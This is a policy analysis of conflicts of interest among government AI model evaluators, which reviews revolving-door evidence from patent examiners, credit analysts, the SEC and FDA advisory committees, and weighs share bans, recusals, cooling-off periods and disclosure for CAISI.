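The best evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched about a million decisions on patent applications between 2001 and 2016 with the examiners who made them. Many examiners leave after a few years to join law firms that file applications for inventors, so they may have ruled on applications filed by their future employers.

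Examiners granted 63% of all applications. Their grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the law firm that later hired them, depending on the statistical controls. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how generous each examiner is and how well each firm does with other examiners.

Other possible employers benefited too. In the strictest comparison, examiners' grant rates were 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the one that hired them. People often choose jobs by location, so the examiners might well have hoped to work at these firms.

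Three findings count against the more innocent explanation that examiners come to admire firms that submit good applications and later apply for jobs there. The patents they granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker. The extra leniency averaged 16 points in years of strong private-sector job growth, against 7.4 points in weak years. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed did not.

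Examiners often showed favour by making applicants narrow their patent claims less. Narrowing a claim usually adds words to it. On average, examination added about 65 words to an application's shortest independent claim, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer if the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner. An AI evaluator could similarly call a weakness "moderate" when "serious" would be fairer.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. This may mean that these examiners made better decisions except when a possible employer was involved, which would fit both the ideas that officials do favours and that they try to show their skill.

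### Credit rating analysts

Credit rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts face a similar temptation because they often go to work for firms they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark for those of departing analysts. They found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no sign of inflation for other firms the analysts covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

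Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, studied how analysts at the rating agency Moody's rated securitised debt, which is backed by pools of loans. Investment banks that sold such debt were more likely to hire accurate analysts, so the prospect of a bank job could reward good work. On average, analysts who moved to a bank had rated its securities no differently from those of other banks. But their performance on the future employer's securities got worse during their last year at Moody's, according to ProMarket.

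Both studies support the American rule that officials must withdraw from work affecting a company once they start seeking a job there. They also suggest a weakness in the rule, because it applies only from the first conversation about a job, and an analyst can hope for one months before that.

### Lawyers and bank regulators

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracked 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil accounting cases filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later left for private law firms.

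SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues while at the agency. The researchers ranked the lawyers' future employers by how many SEC cases they had defended. Having a future employer at the 75th percentile of this ranking, rather than in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages. The SEC was also more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant in these lawyers' cases, and criminal proceedings were more likely.

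This doesn't contradict the patent study, because no lawyer in the sample joined a firm they had faced in a case. The research therefore tests whether people who want industry jobs are lenient in general, and provides little evidence about favours for a particular employer.

deHaan and colleagues could also study only the cases that the SEC brought. If a lawyer had persuaded the agency to drop an investigation, it would not be in their data. The equivalent in AI testing would be a dangerous ability that an evaluator chose not to look for.

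Some of their results do fit favouritism. Damages were lower when the defending law firms employed many former SEC lawyers, who may have influenced their old colleagues. Shen and Tan (2018), in *Individual lawyers, the SEC revolving door, and comment letters*, studied the letters in which the SEC questions companies' filings. Companies represented by former SEC staff negotiated more and amended their filings less. Both findings support limits on former evaluators' contacts with their old teams.

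The evidence on bank regulators mostly suggests that banks don't hire them as a reward for leniency, but it is less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 35,000 online CVs to track people moving between regulators and the private sector. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. The researchers accepted that broad patterns could hide distortions in individual cases.

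Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level, which suggests that the firms wanted help managing risk. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after the hire and concluded that any favours were not flagrant, though they could count only public enforcement actions.

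A much larger study suggests that the average can mislead. Emery and Faccio examined the careers of 1.9 million people in top posts at 373,011 American firms. Firms more prone to cheating received fewer fines after hiring former regulators, while other firms gained nothing on average. Newer work by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang supports the idea that officials try to show their skill. They found that regulators who went through the revolving door had been more active and stricter than others, and had overseen more complex rules.

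Officials who leave a regulator for the industry it oversees can do good as well as harm. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit Firms Benefit From PCAOB Hires by Improving Audit Quality* describes a study of 104 people who left inspection jobs at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors, for senior posts at large audit firms. The researchers concluded that these hires improved the firms' audits. Hiring a good evaluator could likewise make a lab safer.

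But another inspector, Brian Sweet, left the board in 2015 with confidential records on a hard drive and joined KPMG, a firm he had inspected. His pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*. A lab could gain a similar advantage from a government's unused test questions by training its next model to answer them.

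### People who come from industry

The research most relevant to AI evaluators is about SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. Many used to work for the big audit firms that check those statements first. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) found that SEC accountants are less likely to detect an error if their former firm audited the company. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* summarises the study.

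The accountants had no financial stake in the outcome and no continuing relationship with the company or its auditor. Ruth Ames, the invented evaluator, was in much the same position after she sold her shares, so selling them would not have removed this bias.

On this evidence, familiarity with a firm's methods did more harm than good. A former Deloitte accountant should know where Deloitte's audits tend to go wrong, but may also have learned to accept its usual explanations. A former lab researcher could easily have learned to accept the lab's reasons for thinking a safeguard is adequate.

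The bias faded as the accountants gained several years of experience at the SEC. According to the McCombs summary, cooling-off periods typically last only one or two years and mostly cover direct ties. A second McCombs article, *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, says the research suggests that a cooling-off period might be valuable for newly hired regulators. The American one-year impartiality rule already acts as a cooling-off period for AI evaluators, but it could expire before the bias fades.

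An evaluator's tie to a former lab is also more direct than the SEC accountants' tie to their old firm. The accountants were checking the accounts of the firm's clients, whereas Ames would be testing her old lab's own product. This could make her more biased, or less biased if the obvious conflict made her more careful.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who joined the SEC from private law firms, and found no difference in how tough they were. They had career data for only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, 141 of which involved former law-firm lawyers, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also compared the lawyers' results in general, not just in cases involving their old firms. Former insiders could be as tough as anyone else on most companies and still be too trusting of the one they came from.

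If so, a testing body could get most of the benefit of hiring former lab staff by having them test only other labs' models. That works for staff who test one model at a time, but not for those who set policy. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) consider the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and worry more about senior officials who share the industry's outlook.

General rules can also favour a former employer. The McCombs summary describes a 2021 New York Times report on US Treasury officials who had been tax lawyers at the big accounting firms. The officials helped draft tax rules that benefited their former firms' clients, then went back to those firms with promotions and higher pay. The American impartiality rule leaves room for the same problem when AI evaluators work on general testing methods.

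### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Some members have financial ties to the company seeking approval. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared these ties with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

FDA advisory committee members who had ties only to the sponsor had a 63% chance of voting in its favour, compared with 52% for committee members overall, according to The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) found that the ties linked to favourable votes included owning part of the sponsor but not of any competitor.

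The figure was 84% for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Money may not explain all of this, because companies probably choose advisers who already like their products. A researcher who joined a lab because they admired its approach to safety could have the same bias without owning any shares.

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Pham-Kanter also found no detectable bias among those tied to competitors. This somewhat supports the higher American limit on stock in a tested company's rivals, though a drug's competitors may lose less than a lab whose closest rival launches a better model.

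Two earlier, smaller studies found no significant link between financial ties and votes. Pham-Kanter's larger sample made a modest effect easier to detect, but the study can't prove that the ties caused the votes.

Biased votes do not necessarily change a committee's decision. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on research that found conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. One biased member would be much more likely to change the result in a testing team of three than in a large committee.

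The public may also learn little about ties at the FDA that fall short of a formal conflict. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. The study did not test whether these ties changed any votes.

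Under the same impartiality rule that covers AI evaluators, officials can authorise members with such ties to take part. The FDA issues these authorisations at 27% of meetings and has never published them. The American AI testing centre could also keep its authorisations private unless it is required to publish them.

Doctors are also poor judges of their own bias. The New York Times article describes a study of doctors who attended all-expenses-paid events about new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said the invitation would not influence them, but their prescriptions of the drugs nearly tripled. In a survey of radiation oncologists, only 5% thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues. These results are a problem for the American impartiality rule, which asks evaluators to judge their own impartiality first.

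### Does disclosure reduce bias?

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that almost every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure. But in experiments, disclosure has sometimes made advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When the researchers disclosed this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

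The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel that a warning gives them moral permission to exaggerate. They may also exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect. For example, an adviser who thinks a jar holds $20 and expects listeners to reduce any estimate by a fifth could say $25.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people can trust an adviser less after a disclosure but feel more obliged to follow the advice, because refusing would hurt the adviser's interests. A minister reading a test report is unlikely to feel this pressure, but a junior tester might if the team leader disclosed owning shares in the lab and then suggested a generous reading of the results.

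Other experiments have been more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) explain in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that feedback, penalties and social norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. An AI evaluator's bias would probably be unintentional, so readers would find it harder to spot and correct for.

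These findings apply less to private declarations that lead an ethics official or manager to take someone off a test, because the advisers in the experiments announced their conflict and kept advising. METR's disclosure of its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic was closer to the experiments. Readers had no way to work out how far to adjust the result, if at all.

Disclosure may do the most good before the work begins. The New York Times article reported that many doctors were accepting fewer gifts because a new law would make the gifts public. An evaluator who had to publish a shareholding might decide to sell it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), concludes that the benefits of disclosure can outweigh the risks as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

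### What carries over to AI evaluation?

The effects of the revolving door vary between agencies, as *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues, so we can't assume that bias in AI evaluation would be the same size as in patent decisions. But the conditions that produced bias elsewhere give some idea of where to expect it in AI evaluation.

Because there are few leading labs, any favouritism could spread more widely among them. More than half of the patent examiners' leniency extended to other firms near their future employer. An evaluator who would be happy to work at any of four labs has a reason to please them all. Comparing the evaluator's reports on the four labs would then show no difference, even if every report were too lenient.

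On the other hand, labs want people who are good at finding flaws, as OpenAI's hiring of Tomek Korbak and Ollie Matthews from AISI suggests. An evaluator who breaks a safeguard that nobody else could break gives the lab a good reason to hire them. But the lab would probably rather hear about the flaw privately than read about it in a government report. An evaluator who hopes to work at a lab might therefore test its model thoroughly but describe the results too gently, so reviewers should pay particular attention to the wording.

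The sums are larger in AI. Tabakovic and Wollmann put a patent examiner's pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000. Starting salaries at law firms ranged from about $100,000 to as much as $160,000. If a raise of that size was enough to affect decisions, Ames's $249,000 of shares is a serious concern. The drug committee research also links ownership to favourable votes, but it doesn't show how much the bias grows with the size of the stake.

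Small testing teams resemble the patent office more than a drug committee. One examiner made each patent decision, and supervisors had little time to check it. AI evaluators usually work in teams, but only one member may understand a specialised test, such as one that measures whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The other members then offer little protection against that person's bias.

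AI evaluation has an advantage over many kinds of regulation because other people can repeat some of the tests. Researchers could detect bias in patents and credit ratings because they could compare the decisions with benchmarks such as later citations or another agency's rating. For AI, they could count the flaws that outsiders find after a model's release and that the government's test should have caught, then check whether evaluators miss more of them in a former employer's models. Labs would have to keep old versions of their models available, and the method would not work for classified tests.

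Evaluators also have more reason to be accurate when others can check their results. Banks could hire the better credit analysts partly because anyone could compare a published rating with how the debt later performed. When an evaluator's work stays unpublished, its accuracy has less effect on their reputation.

American and British evaluators can't block a model's release, so their favours are less valuable than a patent examiner's. A lab still gains from a good report, because customers and investors may trust it more than the lab's own claims. The AI Office's findings can lead to a fine, so its evaluators have more to offer a lab that wants leniency. They also have more chance to build the tough record that law firms seemed to value in SEC lawyers.

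## Would stricter rules make evaluations more trustworthy, or leave posts empty?

A ban on lab shares would probably make American evaluations more trustworthy without depriving CAISI of many useful recruits. Longer restrictions on past and future employers would hurt a small testing team more. But the case of Collin Burns suggests that ethics rules are only a small part of what deters lab researchers from working for the US government.

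### Collin Burns's four days

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI in April 2026. Accounts of what happened next differ. According to the department's version, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), it picked Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

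The Washington Post reported that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's unnamed sources said that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

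The Post's account explains more, because Commerce gave no reason for reversing its decision. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the department to reply by 1 September with a justification for the removal. No reply appears to be public.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, only to be "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". It is not public how much the stock was worth or whether Burns sold or forfeited it.

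The conflict-of-interest rules did not require anyone to remove him. If he had no Anthropic stock left, the main obstacle to his working on tests of the company's models was the one-year impartiality rule. A deputy could have overseen those tests in the meantime, which would have been awkward for a director but temporary.

An administration may still prefer a director without ties to a company it is fighting. But after such a removal, the remaining evaluators know which lab it is risky to be associated with, and anyone who used to work there has a reason to be harsh on its models. This risk is also harder for candidates to plan for than a one-year recusal, because they can't predict a quarrel between their old employer and the White House.

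### What it costs to join the government

Ruth Ames's case gives a rough idea of the cost. If her lab vested none of her shares early, she forfeited all 1,500 unvested shares, worth $124,500 at $83 each. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) notes that employees typically lose unvested stock when they leave a company, so she would probably have lost hers by moving to a university too.

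She would also take a pay cut. The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) sets the threshold for senior pay at $197,220. If CAISI paid her that much and her lab had paid an assumed $350,000 in cash, she would lose $152,780 a year. Over two years, the pay cut and the forfeited shares would cost her $430,060. Any new shares the lab would have given her would add to this loss.

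None of that cost comes from the conflict-of-interest rules. They affect the 2,500 shares she has already earned, which she has to sell if she wants to work on her old lab's models. A certificate of divestiture can postpone the tax, so she mainly gives up the chance of a later gain. If the price rose by half after she sold, she would miss out on $103,750, less whatever her new investments earned, but she would avoid losing the same amount if it fell by half. The rules are a much bigger problem for someone from an unlisted lab, who may be unable to sell at all.

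The Trump administration has tried to make joining the government less costly. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that restricted stock units earned before government service can vest during it without automatically breaking the ban on outside pay. These units are promises of shares that a company delivers on a schedule. The federal personnel office, OPM, had argued that stock vesting on its original terms is not pay for government work.

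The opinion cleared the way for part of US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. Managers from more than 20 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft, can work for the government while they remain employed by their companies and continue to vest stock, according to beSpacific's *DOJ clears way for government to hire technologists*. There is no sign that any of them test models for CAISI.

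If Ames's lab let her 1,500 shares keep vesting, joining CAISSI would cost her 29% less. But section 208 would bar her from working on the lab's models for another 18 months unless she got a waiver, so she could do less of CAISSI's work. If the lab made this exception only for her, the two-year recusal for special payments could also apply.

### Agencies that ban shares

Some American agencies do not allow their staff to own shares in the companies they oversee. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the ban covers employees, their spouses and their minor children. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet*, it applies to any company that makes at least 10% of its sales from products the agency regulates. It also applies to companies without such sales, including small private drug developers, if their research is likely to lead to regulated products.

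Employees who don't have to file a financial disclosure report may keep a holding worth less than $15,000. Diversified funds and some pensions from former employers are also allowed. The commissioner can grant an exception in exceptional circumstances, which do not include having bought, inherited or married into the shares. Someone who earned unlisted shares in an earlier job and can't sell them could therefore qualify.

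The FDA makes the ban easy to follow. It keeps a searchable list of the publicly traded companies the ban covers. Its drug centre's *CDER Hiring Fact Sheet for Prospective Employees 2023* (2023) also warns job applicants about the ban and notes that even fluoride toothpaste counts as a drug. AISI's job adverts, by contrast, did not mention shares.

The regulation (reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*) exempts special government employees. Outside advisers who serve in that role can therefore keep shares that permanent staff would have to sell, much as in the EU.

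The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also prohibit certain holdings. The Office of Government Ethics' *Supplemental Regulations Quick Reference Chart* (2020) lists their rules, all of which provide for waivers.

A list of named companies would work better for CAISI than the FDA's 10% test. The test would cover Anthropic, which mostly sells AI, but might miss Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, if AI models brought in only 8% of its sales. That share would also be hard to measure, because Google builds its models into products such as search.

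### Does CAISSI have a ban?

CAISI's staff do not appear to be banned from owning lab shares. The 2020 chart lists no special ethics regulation for the Commerce Department or NIST. In January 2026, Commerce also abolished its own regulations on employee conduct. *Removing Unnecessary Department-Specific Regulations Related to Employee Responsibilities and Conduct* (2026) says that government-wide rules and internal orders had made them obsolete. An internal order could still restrict shares, but no public document suggests that one does.

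The difference in rules is arguably justified because the FDA and bank regulators have legal power over companies and CAISI does not. But a bad test result could still affect a lab's share price.

Enforcing a ban would also require checking what people own, and Commerce has struggled with that. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Review* (2026) sampled 40 confidential disclosure forms that new Commerce employees filed in 2025. Only 27 arrived on time, and the department certified 30 within the 60 days allowed. Its ethics officials blamed late notices from human resources, a government shutdown and staff departures. The ethics programme's senior leadership had also changed three times in five months.

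These figures cover the whole department and don't show how well CAISI's staff comply. But even if everyone meets the deadlines, an evaluator could finish a model test before the ethics office finishes its review, because a new employee has 30 days to file the form and the office has 60 days to review it. The FDA sometimes asks applicants for higher-level posts to submit the form before they start, and CAISI could do the same for anyone who will test models.

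### Banning lab shares

A ban would change less in the United States than in Britain, which has no equivalent of section 208's limit on shareholdings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that private auditors of AI companies bar their lead auditors from owning direct equity in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. It doesn't extend the ban to the whole team because many experts own lab equity, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees of privately held labs also find it hard to sell their shares at short notice. The paper has 48 authors, including Dean Ball, who do not necessarily all endorse every claim.

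A government could meet both concerns by letting evaluators keep unlisted shares until their first chance to sell, and keeping those evaluators off affected tests until then. If it could find a buyer, it could also fix the sale price on the first day, as DSIT did for Ian Hogarth. A ban with these exceptions would deter few people with listed shares, because they would lose only the chance of a later gain.

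### Longer recusals in a team of ten

The accountants at the Securities and Exchange Commission who went easy on their old firms took several years to lose that bias, which is a good argument for a recusal longer than the American one-year rule. The strictest rule would exclude anyone who has ever had ties to a lab. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) consider such a blanket exclusion for outside evaluators who work inside labs, and call it "impractical and undesirable" because so few people have the right expertise.

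A longer recusal is less drastic, but it can still take many people away from a small team. Suppose four members of a ten-person CAISSI team came from the same lab. Each joined straight after leaving the lab, stays for three years, and is then replaced by someone else from that lab. If their start dates are evenly spread, the averages are as follows.

| Length of recusal | People barred from the old lab's tests | People available |
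|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| Two years | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Three years | 4 | 6 |

If each test needs five people, the team can normally run two at a time. It could still do so under a three-year recusal if only one of the models came from the old lab. If that lab released two models in the same month, one would have to wait, because only six people could work on them.

Losing specialists could be a bigger problem. Suppose the ten-person team includes two specialists each in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and the four former lab employees are a random selection of the ten. A three-year recusal would then have a 39% chance of removing both specialists in at least one field.

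CAISSI could avoid most of this by recruiting from several labs. If the four came from four different labs, nine people would be available for any test, even with a three-year recusal. It could also apply the longer period only to decisions where bias would do the most damage, such as setting the pass mark and wording the report. After a year, a former employee could build and run tests of their old lab's models.

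Unsold shares would restrict the team more than a longer recusal would. If the four kept large holdings in their old lab, section 208 would bar them from testing its models and probably those of its close rivals. That would leave six people for those tests, enough to run only one at a time. A ban on shares would let the four test at least the rivals' models. If the ban persuaded all four to turn the job down, the team would still have the same six people for those tests, but it would lose the four's help with other work.

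### Banning a return to labs

Patent examiners and credit rating analysts favoured the firms that later hired them, so it would make sense to restrict evaluators' next jobs as well. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could be required to wait before joining a lab they assessed or one of its competitors. They note that nuclear regulation, banking supervision and auditing already have cooling-off periods.

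The same paper acknowledges that such a rule limits people's careers and could make recruitment harder. The effect would be severe in AI because there are so few leading labs. A ban covering competitors would cover most of the industry, and a researcher who wanted to keep working on frontier models might have nowhere else to work. A permanent ban would also remove the incentive to impress future employers with good work, an incentive that may have made some officials at other regulators stricter.

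A paid wait of six months would be easier to defend. CAISSI could keep departing evaluators on its payroll, doing work that gives them no access to labs' secrets, while the confidential information they already have goes out of date. At a salary of $197,220, this would cost $98,610 per person. If two members of a ten-person team left for labs each year, the total would be about 2% of CAISSI's $10 million budget. The wait would not stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of a job, because the job would still be there six months later. An outside review of the evaluator's last few reports would do more to address that problem.

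### Publishing evaluators' interests

Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. For government evaluators, such registers would pose a security risk as well as a privacy one, because a foreign intelligence service would find it useful to know who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, where they used to work and how much money they have. Disclosure can also make biased advice worse, as happened in the experiments with jars of coins.

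A government could avoid most of the security risk by publishing a short statement with each test instead of a register of names. It might read: "Eight people worked on this test. Two had worked for the developer in the past three years. None owned its shares, and one colleague was recused." American audit firms already do something similar. Before they accept an engagement, and every year after, they must describe to the client in writing any relationships that could affect their independence.

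A lab could probably guess which two people in a team of ten the statement referred to, but the lab would already know who its former employees are, and the statement would not reveal anyone's wealth. Researchers could also use these statements to look for bias across many tests, which would be more useful than warning the readers of any one report.

### Mixing former lab staff with outsiders

If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent lab employees work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, while someone else led the audit. In a government test, a former employee could explain how the lab's safeguards work, while evaluators without ties to the lab chose the attacks and scored the results.

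The paper acknowledges that the lead could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. It argues that people could get around any conflict-of-interest rule this way, and suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature would add little assurance if the lead couldn't follow the technical argument, so the lead would still need enough expertise to disagree with the former lab employee.

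CAISI should not copy the subcontracting part. Section 208 does not normally cover contractors' staff, so the person with the strongest ties to the lab would escape the strictest rule on shares. It would be safer to hire that person as a government employee with a narrow role, or to write a ban on lab shares into the contract.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews to keep them from growing too close to a lab. Each new team would have to learn the lab's systems from scratch, and a small institute may not have enough people to rotate. As an alternative, Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' coworkers who don't work inside the lab review the findings. CAISSI could do this with a single outside reviewer, which would take far fewer people than replacing the whole team.

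### Paying evaluators more

Higher pay would make strict rules easier to accept. Closing the $152,780 pay gap that Ames assumes for ten researchers would cost about $1.5 million a year, or 15% of CAISSI's budget. AISI has already offered higher pay for a chief research officer.

A bigger salary doesn't change an evaluator's loyalty to old colleagues, and governments can't keep up if labs raise their pay in response. But a government doesn't have to match a lab's offer, because some researchers will accept a pay cut to do public work, as Burns apparently did. A smaller gap would let more of them afford it. Congress would get more for its money by paying more to the few evaluators who lead tests, on the condition that they sell their lab shares and accept a paid waiting period before joining a lab.

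Money would not reassure a candidate who feared being treated like Burns. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that around the time Burns was removed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. If the White House has a say in who runs CAISI, Commerce should get its agreement before a candidate resigns from a lab, gives up shares and moves across the country.
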